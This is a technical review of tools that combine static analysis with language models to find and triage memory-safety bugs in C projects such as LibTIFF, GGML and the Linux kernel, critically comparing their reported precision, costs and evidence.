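### Slice: from 1,722 candidates to one

Slice, the tool noperator describes in *slice*, uses static analysis to find pairs of functions in which one may free an object and the other may use it afterward. A language model then reads the functions in full. Despite its name, the tool does not compute backward slices.

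The test case was a known use after free in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, CVE-2025-37778. When a client's attempt to log in again with the Kerberos protocol failed, one function freed the user's record and its caller then read it. Sean Heelan, another security researcher, had earlier tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find the same bug by reading selected code. o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 when Heelan gave it more code.

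noperator used CodeQL in a mode that does not require building the program. This makes it easier to analyze part of a large project, but it leaves out code that compiles only when certain options are on. noperator edited the source to include more of that code. CodeQL's standard use-after-free queries did not find the bug, so noperator wrote a much more permissive one.

| Stage | What it looks for | Candidates left |
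|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | an object that the code may free and later use | 1,722 |
| Tree-sitter, a code parser | a chain of at most three calls between the two functions | 217 |
| GPT-5 mini | a use that can follow the free and involves the same object | 9 |
| GPT-5 | conditions in which the program would access freed memory | 1 |

Tree-sitter also retrieves the source code that the models read. The one remaining candidate was the known bug, which Slice found in all 10 repeated runs at an average cost of $3.35.

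The selection nearly doubled the total amount of text. The server's directory has 26,400 lines, or about 204,000 tokens, while the prompts for the 217 candidates came to nearly 395,000 tokens because the same functions appeared repeatedly. But the prompts averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens, and each contained a question about one specific pair of operations. The improvement over Heelan's result may come from these narrower questions, the newer models, or both.

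The experiment is also an easy test in some ways. noperator knew which directory held the bug, and checked that the CodeQL query found the bug before using a model. The result shows that the later stages can keep one real bug while discarding 1,721 other candidates, but not how many real bugs the same settings would discard in unfamiliar code.

### Three meanings of reachability

Slice's call-chain test checks one kind of reachability, a term that has at least three meanings across tools. Suppose a program calls the toy decoder only for version 1 of its picture format, but an earlier function now rejects every version 1 file.

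| Meaning | In this program |
|---|---|
| A chain of calls leads from an entry point to the function | Yes, the call is still in the code |
| A test harness links the function, so a test can run it | Yes, if someone writes a harness for the decoder |
| Some real input gets to the function | No, the program rejects every such file first |

An entry point is a function that receives outside data or starts the program. Searching the call graph for a chain of calls from an entry point takes little compute, and codebadger's reachability tool does only this. The search ignores the conditions under which each call happens, so it would report the decoder as reachable.

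The second meaning of reachability is whether a test harness can run the function. It can do so only if the compiled test program contains the function, so REVELIO looks for the function in the program's symbol table, which lists its functions. A harness may also bypass checks that the real program makes. *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (2025) generates harnesses for individual functions and calls. Such a harness could run the decoder and make AddressSanitizer report the overflow, even though no real file could cause it.

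Showing that code is reachable in the third sense requires supplying an input through the program's normal entry point and observing where it goes. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model proposes a bug from the source code, then a harness triggers the bug "to prove reachability". Triggering the bug is much better evidence than a call chain. But if the harness calls the faulty function directly, someone still has to show that real input could produce the same values. The Magma tests also showed that an input can reach faulty code without triggering the bug.

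### Call graphs and function pointers

To build a call graph, a tool parses each function, finds the calls in its body and connects it to the functions they name. This works well for direct calls such as `read_row(...)`. An indirect call goes through a function pointer, so the code at that point doesn't name the function that will run. LibTIFF calls its pixel-conversion routines this way, so a graph built only from names would have no edge to them, and a filter could wrongly discard them as unreachable. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 58,000 indirect calls in the Linux 5.1 kernel.

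*Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* treats a function as a possible target of an indirect call if the program takes the function's address and its parameter and return types match the call. This keeps most of the real targets but can add many false ones, so the model may have to read code that no input reaches.

The methods give very different results on the web server nginx. Each nginx module supplies a table of functions, and the server calls the function at a particular position in each table. During test runs, one line of code that makes these calls called 25 functions. An analysis that tracks pointer values found none because it could not follow the values through the array that holds the tables. Matching by type gave 41 functions, since two other positions in the table have the same type. A method based on a language model found all 25, plus 17 wrong ones.

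FACET, the system Li, Wu and colleagues built, finds which table position the call uses, then collects the functions the program stores there. For this call, it gets exactly the 25. It uses a language model only for cases its rules cannot decide. On 14 C programs, FACET reduced the average number of possible targets per call from 25.9 to 5.2. Its results also included 98% of the targets the team observed in test runs, up from 77%. Those runs executed only some of the indirect calls (170 of 1,957 in libxml2), so accuracy on the rest is unknown.

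Better call graphs can help find bugs. The team used FACET's graphs to find 17 bugs in C programs, and maintainers have confirmed 12 of them. Three were in the kernel's ext4 file system and had been there for at least 14 years.

### OpenAnt: filtering a repository by entry points

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) applies reachability filtering to whole repositories. The open-source system, from the security company Knostic, first extracts every function and builds a call graph. It then makes a unit for each function, containing the function, the functions it calls (by default up to three levels down), and a note on whether outside input can reach it. A model can read a unit without loading the rest of the repository.

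OpenAnt filters the units before it uses a language model. It identifies entry points such as web request handlers, command-line handlers and functions that read files, then follows function calls from them until it finds no new functions. It drops every unit whose function it didn't reach.

The filter reduced the number of functions from 15,232 to 390 (97.4%) for OpenSSL, and from 64,132 to 2,281 (96.4%) across eight projects. Models then classify the remaining functions by their exposure to outside input, look for vulnerabilities, and try to work out an attack. A final stage tests the surviving findings by running code.

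| Stage | OpenSSL | All eight projects |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 15,232 | 64,132 |
| Reachable from an entry point | 390 | 2,281 |
| Exposed to outside input | 49 | 586 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 28 | 376 |
| Still plausible after a simulated attack | 3 | 190 |
| Reproduced by running a test | 1 | 144 |

The whole evaluation cost $1,461. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the filter.

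Korda and Evron report how much code the filter removes, but they did not measure how many known vulnerabilities were in the discarded functions. The risk of discarding vulnerable code seems high for C libraries. All of a library's public functions are potential entry points because other programs can call them, but most of the paper's patterns for recognizing entry points come from web frameworks. In describing the call graph, Korda and Evron also don't explain how OpenAnt handles function pointers, which OpenSSL uses heavily. The 390 functions may therefore be only a small part of the code that outside data can reach.

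Reported counts of reachable units can vary considerably for the same project. For Grafana, a monitoring program with 18,500 functions, the paper reports 994, while Knostic's *Introducing OpenAnt* reports 2,379. Neither explains the difference.

OpenAnt covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, Go, C and C++, Ruby, and PHP. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists all of these except Go and Python as beta. OpenSSL was the only C project among the eight, and OpenAnt reproduced just one finding there. Most of the other findings were web vulnerabilities, such as missing authorization checks. The simulated attacker can only use a browser, which suits web applications better than libraries that decode files.

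Knostic reports that C units are especially likely to exceed a model's input limit, because C functions depend on many other functions and on long chains of header files. Leaving out dependencies that seem less risky makes a unit fit, but may remove the code that explains a bug.

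## Agents that explore a repository through analysis tools

LLMxCPG and OpenAnt choose the code before a model judges it, whereas an agent can look up missing code as it works. For example, it can read a function, find where one of its values comes from, and then search for a check on that value. A text search for `width` finds every line that mentions the name, but doesn't show which of those lines affect a particular width. A code property graph records those dependences, so some recent systems let agents query the graph.

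### Codebadger: graph queries as named tools

The simplest design is to let the model write its own queries, but general-purpose models did this badly in the LLMxCPG tests. Models call functions that Joern's query language does not have or get the syntax wrong, especially when a query must follow several connections in a row. Lekssays attributes the poor performance to a shortage of examples in the training data.

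LLMxCPG dealt with the problem by training a model to write queries. Codebadger, which Lekssays published in March 2026, instead gives the agent tools that run prewritten queries. It is a server between the agent and Joern. The agent first gives it a repository, and Joern builds the graph in an isolated container. When the agent then calls a tool, the server runs the matching query and returns code or structured data. Codebadger works with many different agents because it uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools.

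| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `get_codebase_summary` | the size of the codebase |
| `list_methods`, `get_method_source` | names of functions, and the code of one of them |
| `list_calls`, `get_call_graph` | which functions call which |
| `find_taint_sources`, `find_taint_sinks`, `find_taint_flows` | sources, sinks and the paths between them |
| `get_data_dependencies` | where a value comes from |
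| `find_bounds_checks` | checks on the limits of a memory access |
| `get_program_slice` | the statements that affect a chosen line or call |
| `run_cpgql_query` | the result of a query that the agent writes itself |

In the toy decoder, an agent could use `find_taint_sinks` to find the call to `malloc`, `get_data_dependencies` to trace `size` back to the multiplication, and `find_bounds_checks` to look for a limit on the width.

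The last tool in the table requires the agent to write its own queries, which is the problem codebadger was meant to solve. The agent used this tool in two of the three published case studies, and Lekssays reports that the model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, still sometimes failed to write working queries. Like Joern, codebadger has difficulty with timing bugs, and building a graph of the Linux kernel takes a lot of memory.

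### The GGML audit

In the first case study, the agent examined how GGML, the tensor library, accesses memory. The summary tool counted 198,006 calls among the library's 8,667 functions. The agent then used the 54 allocations as sources and the more than 300 dangerous operations as sinks. Allocations are an odd choice of source because they bring in no outside data. A path from an allocation shows where the program uses that memory, but not whether a file or network message can influence the use.

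Next, the agent retrieved the code around suspicious operations and wrote queries of its own. One found more than 20 allocations that use arithmetic to set their size. Another found over 100 calls that write formatted text into fixed-size buffers, though most of these calls looked safe.

The final list had three main suspicions:

- calls to `alloca`, which takes memory from the program's limited stack, with no upper bound on the size
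- integer overflows in the calculation of allocation sizes
- unchecked pointer arithmetic that might cause out-of-bounds reads

The agent also noted 12 other issues, such as failing to check whether a request for more memory had succeeded.

None of these is a confirmed bug. Lekssays describes no test run, sanitizer report or maintainer's response for any of them. Lekssays does mention reporting a vulnerability in "a popular machine learning framework" to its maintainers, but does not say whether it was one of the suspected GGML bugs.

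These suspicions need confirmation because safe code often contains the same patterns. The second resembles the toy decoder's mistake, but the toy decoder calculates its size in 32 bits. Programs on 64-bit machines usually calculate sizes in 64 bits, where the result wraps only above about 18 billion gigabytes, so an overflow would require extremely large numbers in the calculation. The audit did reduce 8,667 functions to about 15 suspicions that a person could check, but the number of real bugs it missed is unknown.

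### The LibTIFF case, call by call

The second case study went further, because the agent tested its suspicion by running the library. Lekssays gave it an old version of LibTIFF and asked it to look for buffer underflows (accesses before the start of a buffer) in one file, `tif_getimage.c`. This file converts images of many kinds into ordinary color pixels. The agent proceeded as follows:

1. With `list_methods`, it found the functions that read tiles and strips, the blocks in which a TIFF file stores its pixels.
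2. With `get_method_source`, it read two of these functions and noticed that they calculate a position in a buffer from unchecked offsets.
3. With `list_calls`, it looked for the origin of the offsets and found that they come from fields of a structure called `TIFFRGBAImage`.
4. With `get_data_dependencies`, it traced the position backward and confirmed that the column offset affects it.
5. With `find_bounds_checks`, it found that the only checks came after the memory access.
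6. With `run_cpgql_query`, it confirmed that nothing compared the offsets with the size of the image or tile beforehand.
7. With `get_program_slice`, it collected the statements behind the calculation. It then wrote a small test program, and compiled it and the library with AddressSanitizer.

For an image stored in strips, the calculation is

position = (row within the strip × bytes per row) + (column offset × samples per pixel)

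where the samples are the color values of a pixel. If the column offset is smaller than the image's width, the position stays within the row. A larger offset can move it past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer reported a one-byte read outside an allocated block, in the function that the agent had predicted. So the agent had found a real bug, although it was an overflow and not the underflow that the task mentioned. The report concerned a read, not a write.

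### Had anyone reported it?

LibTIFF's developers had fixed the bug on June 25, 2025, although Lekssays presents it as "previously unreported". The agent found the fix in the project's history after confirming the bug. The new code rejects a column offset outside the image and otherwise copies only the pixels to the right of the offset. When the agent repeated its test on the current version, the library returned an error message instead of reading out of bounds.

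The fix reached users in LibTIFF 4.7.1, released on September 18, 2025. openSUSE's change list for the package includes "several fixes to avoid buffer overflows" in `TIFFReadRGBAImage`, the function named in the title of the June change. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of that month, so the agent must have rediscovered a bug that the developers had already fixed. The bug was "unreported" only in the sense that Lekssays found no CVE entry or security advisory for it.

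The agent also had a lot of help, because someone had already picked a version with the bug, the right file and a closely related type of error. The phrase "buffer underflow" also appears in LibTIFF's description of another bug in the same file, CVE-2025-9900, so the task may have been based on that bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have learned about the June fix in training if its knowledge ends in January 2025, as Lekssays states. But the agent could evidently read the project's history, and the paper mentions nothing that prevented this before it found the bug.

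### Who can set the offset?

According to Lekssays, the sanitizer report shows that an attacker could exploit the bug with "TIFF files containing malicious col_offset values". LibTIFF's documentation and code do not support this. According to LibTIFF's *TIFFRGBAImage* manual page, the calling program constructs a `TIFFRGBAImage` structure, passes it to the decoding function, and can decode the same image several times with different settings. In the copy of LibTIFF included in ReactOS, an open-source operating system, the code that initializes this structure sets `col_offset` to zero and does not read it from the file.

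The offsets change only if the calling program changes them, directly or through another LibTIFF function. One such function reads a single strip and takes the row from its caller, and a similar one reads tiles. Rouault (2023), in *TIFFReadRGBAStrip/TIFFReadRGBATile*, added checks on the row and column that callers pass to these two functions. By the time of the agent's test, the remaining danger was mainly in programs that set the offsets directly.

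An image file could still cause the bad read if a program always skips a fixed number of columns and the image is narrower than that. A program could also take the offset from an untrusted user. Lekssays names no program that does either. The agent triggered the bug with a test program that set the offset itself, which doesn't show that a file can trigger it in an image viewer.

The agent mistakenly treated a setting chosen by the calling program as if it came from an attacker, probably because the paper describes the offsets as "user-controlled". The user of a library is normally another program, whose author has no reason to attack the library.

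CVE-2025-9900, an out-of-bounds write in LibTIFF, illustrates this distinction. A security researcher reported it in May 2025, and version 4.7.1 fixed it. In *libtiff 4.7.0*, Hoffmann (2025) investigated which programs it affects. The bug appears when a program requests fewer rows than the image has, which LibTIFF's documentation allows. When a program did this, an ordinary image had the same effect as the specially made file. GIMP, ImageMagick and Evince showed no obvious problem with the special file, apparently because they request the full size. Hoffmann had not checked every place where they call the function, and presented the conclusion as a basis for discussion.

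That bug has a CVE entry even though it too depends on the calling program. The bug that codebadger's agent found was also worth fixing, since a library should reject a bad offset, but Lekssays did not show that it was a vulnerability in any application.

### The libxml2 patch, and what case studies can show

The third case study was a repair of CVE-2025-6021, an integer overflow in libxml2 that makes the library allocate too little memory for a name and then write past the end. Lekssays gave the agent the original bug report, including an input that triggered the bug and the sanitizer's output. Without internet access, the agent traced the lengths that determine the size of the copy and produced a patch on its first attempt. Lekssays says the patch closely matches the maintainers' own. However, the paper describes a variable, `total_len`, that does not appear in the patch it prints, and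 does not mention rerunning the triggering input after the repair.

These case studies show that an agent can use graph tools to trace a value across a large C library, and that at least once this led to a memory error that a sanitizer confirmed. Lekssays does not report how many times the agent ran, its success rate or what the runs cost. In Sean Heelan's experiment, o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, and a case study of one of those successes would have looked just as impressive.

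The case studies also do not show that the graph was necessary, because Lekssays did not run the same agent with only plain file reading and text search. LibTIFF is a poor test of this anyway, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have read the entire patched file in one prompt. Rouault's patch edits `tif_getimage.c` at line 3,224, so the file has more than 3,000 lines, or more than 30,000 tokens. Lekssays acknowledges that codebadger still needs a large benchmark evaluation.

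### RepoAudit: the model traces the data itself

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPOAUDIT*, measured how often their agent was right. RepoAudit takes almost the opposite approach to codebadger. A simple parser finds functions and calls, but the language model works out how data flows inside each function. The code therefore does not have to compile, and nobody has to model pointers or write graph queries.

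Suppose that the toy decoder has a function `find_palette`, which returns the address of a picture's color table, or a null pointer if the picture has none. Another function, `draw`, uses the result. To look for null-pointer bugs, RepoAudit would work like this:

1. The *initiator* searches the code with short patterns and finds the null value in `find_palette`.
2. The *explorer* gives the model that one function. The model identifies which pointers refer to the same thing, picks out the relevant statements, and lists the possible paths. On one of them, the function returns the null pointer.
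3. The explorer stores this result in the agent's memory.
4. Because the value leaves the function, the explorer looks up the callers and gives the model `draw`. If `draw` uses the pointer without a check, RepoAudit has a candidate bug.
5. The *validator* tests the candidate. If `draw` runs only for pictures that have a color table, the path is impossible, and RepoAudit discards it.

For a function f and a value v at statement s, the memory holds

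M(f, v@s) = {(p₁, F₁), (p₂, F₂), …}

where each pᵢ is a path through the function and Fᵢ is the set of places that the value reaches on that path. If the explorer arrives at the same function with the same value again, it uses the stored result. Without this reuse, the cost was three to four times higher on average, and 30 times higher in the worst case.

RepoAudit's validator first uses a parser to reject any claimed flow in which a value would have to reach a statement that runs before the value exists. A model then checks whether the conditions in different functions contradict each other. MemHint used Z3 for a similar purpose. The model's reasoning is easier to apply to loops and pointers than Z3, but it provides no proof.

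Guo and colleagues tested RepoAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 15 projects, some of them parts of the Linux kernel, averaging 251,000 lines of code. They searched five projects for null-pointer bugs, five for memory leaks and five for use-after-free bugs. Earlier researchers had reported bugs in all 15. RepoAudit reported 51 bugs, of which 40 were real, a precision of 78.43%.

| Bug type | Already known | New | False reports |
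|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Memory leak | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Use after free | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **19** | **11** |

According to the paper's text, developers had already fixed 14 of the 19 new bugs in the latest versions, but according to the caption of its results table, 14 were still present in those versions.

Tracing one function at a time helped considerably. The same model found one of the 40 bugs when the team gave it only the function where each bug took effect, and 10 when they gave it all the functions involved. The model is old, and current models would probably do much better with the same prompt. Removing the instruction to pick out relevant statements cut the real bugs found from 40 to 21 and raised the false reports from 11 to 31. Removing the validator raised the false reports to 38.

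An audit took 26 minutes and cost $2.54 on average, but the cost varied with the number of starting points. One audit of 220,000 lines from the text library ICU required 662 prompts and cost $18.15. The kernel's sound code has 1.4 million lines, but its audit required only one prompt and cost $0.03. The initiator's patterns almost certainly matched at most one starting point there, even though sound drivers allocate memory in many places. The $2.54 average therefore covers following only a selected set of values, and a general search of the same projects would cost more.

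Infer could run on only 8 of the 15 projects, where it found 7 of the bugs it was looking for and made 2 false reports. RepoAudit found 29 bugs in those 8 projects. In the camera library libfreenect, however, Infer found 5 real null-pointer bugs and RepoAudit found 1, so RepoAudit missed at least 4, even though it reproduced every bug in the benchmark. RepoAudit also follows a value through at most 4 functions, so it will miss bugs where the value passes through more.

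### The 185 further bugs

Guo and colleagues then ran RepoAudit on nine actively maintained projects and found 185 more bugs. Developers confirmed 95 and fixed another 79. This is much stronger evidence of practical value than codebadger's case studies, because developers who know the code accepted most of the reports.

These results are weak evidence about memory safety. Of the 185 bugs, 107 were null-pointer bugs, 75 were memory leaks and only 3 were uses after free. Developers had not confirmed or fixed any of those three when the paper appeared, so all 174 accepted reports concern null pointers or leaks. Most of the bugs also came from two projects. The networking library libuv had 86 of the null-pointer bugs, and the caching server memcached had 67 of the leaks. Bugs that cluster like this often repeat one mistake, such as never checking whether an allocation succeeded.

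RepoAudit did not look for out-of-bounds accesses, so its evaluation did not test the reasoning needed to find them. A null pointer is easy to follow because it stays null until the program replaces it. To detect the toy decoder's overflow, the model would have to track both the size of the block and the amount of data written to it, and compare them for every possible input.

### VulAgentRL: training a model to investigate

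Codebadger and RepoAudit use general-purpose models and guide them with tools or instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, instead trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to query a code property graph. Their system, VulAgentRL, receives one function and can request its callers, the functions it calls, and the flow of data between them. It then classifies the function as vulnerable or safe, names the type of weakness, and cites the parts of the graph that support its answer.

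The team first checked how often such queries are needed. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (72%) could not be classified correctly from their own code alone. In most cases, the missing evidence was inside a function that the vulnerable one called. One example is an out-of-bounds read, since fixed, in PJSIP, a library for internet calls. The function reads the next character of a message, but whether that character is inside the buffer depends on a structure defined elsewhere and on what the caller has already read.

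In the first of two training stages, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, investigated functions with the same graph tools. For vulnerable functions, it received the type of weakness as a hint, and it had to look for evidence against any bug it suspected. The small model learned to imitate the investigations that reached the right answer and cited nodes near the function.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors those that score well. Each attempt received the reward

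R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.2 × weakness type

The verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The weakness type counts only for vulnerable functions, with half credit for a closely related type. The evidence score compares the cited nodes with those that the larger model cited:

evidence = 2PR′ / (P + R′)

P is the share of the small model's cited nodes that match the larger model's, and R′ is the share of the larger model's nodes that the small model found. For example, if the larger model cited six nodes and the small model cited four, two of which match, then P = 1/2, R′ = 1/3 and the evidence score is 0.4. If the verdict and weakness type are also right, the total reward is 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.88. The small model made eight attempts at each function, and training reinforced the attempts with above-average rewards.

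The title overstates the graph's role by calling it the verifier. Each node has a fixed number, so the comparison is exact and needs no third model as a judge. But it shows only that two models cited the same nodes, not that those nodes show a bug, and it gives no credit for good evidence that the larger model overlooked.

The reward for evidence nevertheless had the largest effect of the three. The main test used pairs of functions from PrimeVul, one vulnerable and one fixed, and counted a pair as correct only if the model classified both functions correctly.

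| Training so far | Pairs correct | Accuracy | Tool calls per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 52.3% | 0 |
| Imitation of the larger model | 26.4% | 54.5% | 7.6 |
| + reward for the verdict | 27.7% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| + reward for the weakness type | 28.9% | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| + reward for evidence | 37.8% | 63.3% | 4.3 |

When rewarded only for its verdict, the model labeled both versions vulnerable in 32% of pairs, compared with 19% under the full reward. Without the first stage, the model never called a tool, so reinforcement learning had no successful investigations to strengthen.

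Claude Opus 4.7 classified 27.3% of the pairs correctly, but it saw only the function's own code. The team reports no score for Opus 4.7 with the graph tools, which the model had used when producing the training examples, so the comparison does not show that the small model investigates better than a large one. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 42% with plain file tools in Pinzger and colleagues' test, which used a different selection from PrimeVul. The small model's advantage is probably its lower cost.

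The model's false positives would be a serious problem in a real library, where vulnerable functions are rare. When the test set had 16 safe functions for each vulnerable one, the model found 67% of the vulnerable functions, but only 11% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. It wrongly flagged almost a third of the safe ones. At that rate, it would flag about 2,700 of GGML's 8,667 functions even if none of them were vulnerable.

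## Language models that sort the warnings of static analyzers

An agent that searches a codebase freely has to decide where to look and what kind of bug to look for. A static analyzer's warning specifies a line and a type of mistake, so a language model only has to judge whether the bug is real. IRIS, MemHint and KNighter all include a step like this, and some other systems use a model almost only for this step.

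Sorting is needed because static analyzers produce so many warnings. Simcha Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, ran selected CodeQL queries on several open-source projects. In *Vulnhalla*, Kosman (2025) estimates that reviewing the results at three minutes per warning would take one person more than two years of full-time work, which implies around 100,000 warnings. CodeQL produced 46,589 warnings for FFmpeg alone.

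### How Vulnhalla supplies context

Vulnhalla, the open-source tool that Kosman built, gives a model each warning and the function that contains the flagged line. The model can then request more code, such as the function's caller or the definition of a structure.

Kosman first tried to answer these requests with new CodeQL queries, which took about 2.5 minutes each. One query for each FFmpeg warning would have taken 81 days of continuous computing. Kosman's figure of almost 11 months seems to assume eight-hour working days. Vulnhalla instead runs a few queries at the start and saves the location of every function, structure, global variable and macro in tables. A lookup then takes about three seconds, which cuts the total from 81 days to less than two.

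Even with the relevant code, a model did not always judge a warning correctly. Kosman wrote a short, safe program that reads up to 16 characters into a 17-byte buffer and copies them into another buffer of the same size. CodeQL warns about this because the copy's length depends on the source buffer rather than the destination. Kosman then asked ChatGPT-5.1 whether the warning was real.

| What the model received | Answer |
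|---|---|
| The flagged line | Needs more code |
| The line and four lines on each side | Needs more code |
| The whole program | A bug (wrong) |
| The whole program and four questions | Not a bug (right) |

The questions cover where the program declares the two buffers and how large they are, where their values come from, what checks apply to them, and what else changes them. To answer, the model has to work out both sizes before it gives a verdict. Kosman wrote a different set of questions for each type of warning. The test used one tiny program, so it illustrates the idea without measuring how much the questions help.

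### What two days and $80 produced

Kosman ran Vulnhalla on 100 popular C repositories. It helped find seven vulnerabilities with CVE entries in two days of work, for under $80. They are in the Linux kernel, FFmpeg, the Redis database and four smaller projects. *Flaw And Order* (Kosman, 2025), the slides for a conference talk, lists an eighth.

Kosman gives results for 14 CodeQL rules. Nearly all the real findings come from the three rules that concern `scanf`, a family of standard C functions that read values from text.

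| CodeQL rules | Warnings | Left after the model's review | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three `scanf` rules | 685 | 223 | 137 |
| Eleven other rules | 1,967 | 219 | 7 |
| **Total** | **2,652** | **442** | **144** |

The `scanf` rules flag calls that put no limit on the length of a string, or whose result the program does not check properly. These mistakes are often visible near the call. The other rules cover harder cases, such as use after free and unsafe copies, and 97% of the warnings that the model kept from them were false. The vulnerabilities in FFmpeg and the Linux kernel came from the `scanf` rules, and the one in Redis came from one of the other rules. "Real" means only that the warning was correct, so some of the 144 may be in test code or in functions that nothing calls.

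At three minutes each, a person could review the 2,652 warnings in about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Vulnhalla saved weeks of work in this experiment, not two years. The CVE entries are public, but the other figures come from CyberArk, which made the tool. Kosman does not report how many of the 2,210 warnings the model discarded were real bugs.

### BugLens: a fixed routine for each warning

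*Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents BugLens, a system that sorts taint warnings about Linux kernel drivers, most of them from an analyzer called Suture. BugLens makes models follow the steps of a conventional program analysis, whereas Kosman's questions don't constrain the model's reasoning after it has answered them.

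About 90% of Suture's warnings are false, for two main reasons. Sometimes the flagged operation is harmless, such as an overflow in the kernel's clock counter, which wraps around by design. In other cases the operation would be dangerous, but the program has already checked the value in a way that Suture does not account for.

BugLens first filters out warnings about harmless operations. It tells the model to ignore every check in the code and assume that an attacker can set the tainted value to anything. If the operation still couldn't cause harm, BugLens discards the warning. Ignoring the checks at this stage prevents the model from dismissing a bug because of a check that doesn't work.

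The model then examines the checks. Suppose that the toy decoder calls this function before it multiplies the width by the height:

```c
void check_size(int trusted, uint32_t width, uint32_t height) {
    if (trusted)
        return;
    if (width > 10000 || height > 10000)
        exit(1);
}
```

BugLens would take the model through four steps:

1. Find the conditions for reaching the dangerous operation. The multiplication runs whenever `check_size` returns.
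2. Trace the tainted values backward and collect the checks on them. The model finds the call to `check_size` and requests the function's code.
3. Work out what each check guarantees on each path. If `trusted` is set, the width and height can be any 32-bit numbers. Otherwise, neither can exceed 10,000.
4. Decide whether the bug is still possible. Unless the rest of the program ensures that `trusted` is never set for an outside file, the multiplication can overflow, so BugLens keeps the warning.

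A model that only had to say whether the warning was real might notice the limit of 10,000 and stop there.

The instructions also include worked examples of the difference between rejecting a value that is too large and lowering it to the limit, which models often get wrong. Suppose the decoder copies `width` into a second variable, `w`. If it rejects files where `w` is above 10,000, `width` is also within the limit in any file it accepts. If it instead lowers `w` to 10,000 and continues, `width` keeps its old value, and a later line that uses `width` is still unsafe.

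### What the routine gained and lost

With OpenAI's o3-mini model, BugLens reduced Suture's 251 warnings to 33, of which 24 were real. Precision rose from 10% to about 73% (the paper gives 0.72), and BugLens discarded no known bugs.

Suture's creators had already reviewed the same warnings, partly by hand, and dismissed four of those 24 bugs as false alarms. Li and colleagues recognized these four as real when they examined the warnings BugLens had kept. Two are in the kernel's sound code and two are in its code for I2C, a simple connection between chips.

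The team compared the routine with asking a single question, "Is this case from static analysis report vulnerable?", on 120 warnings about the sound code, of which 22 were real and 98 false. The table gives results for four of the six models.

| Model | Real bugs missed, single question | Real bugs missed, BugLens | False alarms kept, single question | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
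| o3-mini | 18 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 51 | 2 |

The routine removed most of the false alarms for these models, but it made Gemini and Claude miss more real bugs. Li and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident once it finds something that looks like a check. They also wrote part of the guidance in response to errors they saw during development, so tuning may partly explain the o3-mini result. The o3-mini run cost $8.62 and took about four hours.

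BugLens accepts the data flows that the analyzer reports. The team traced five of ten remaining false alarms to mistakes in those flows or other limits of the analyzer. Four came from the model's poor grasp of C, the hardware or the kernel, and one from an error of judgment.

### The successor: an analyzer makes the decision

Three of the four BugLens researchers and two new colleagues later found that the system can discard many real bugs (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, they begin by observing that a single run of the program that triggers the error is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing the warning requires showing that no run triggers the error. A plausible explanation from a model cannot show that.

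One example is a bug in an Android sound driver, with a public vendor patch, that both human reviewers and an earlier model-based filter had missed. The driver rejects any count above 16, then uses the count to limit a loop that writes to an array of 16 entries. The count is a signed 64-bit number, but the loop's limit has only 32 bits. A negative count passes the check, and converting it to 32 bits can produce a positive number that is too large for the array.

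The new system, EVIDENT, relies on Eva, part of the Frama-C analysis platform, for the final decision. Eva uses a method called abstract interpretation, which calculates the values each variable could have, without running the program, and reports every error that those values allow. In the toy decoder with a working limit of 10,000 pixels, Eva could establish that the product never exceeds 400 million. Abstract interpretation is too slow to apply precisely to a whole kernel.

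EVIDENT therefore has the model write a harness for each warning, a small C program that sets up the necessary data and calls the relevant driver code. Eva analyzes the harness together with that code. A careless harness could hide a bug, for instance by restricting the driver's count to the normal range of 0 to 16. EVIDENT requires the harness to give every numeric input the full range of its type, and then checks that:

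- the harness has not narrowed any input before the driver code starts
- Eva's analysis reaches the suspicious operation
- the analysis does not skip part of the reported data flow and then reach a later part

If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries to repair the harness. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. It keeps all other warnings, including those for which it could not get a usable result.

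The test used 200 warnings, 160 false and 40 real. Li and colleagues also ran BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the full kernel source. They switched off BugLens's first stage because they were testing only whether an error could occur, not whether it would do harm.

| Model | System | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
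| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |

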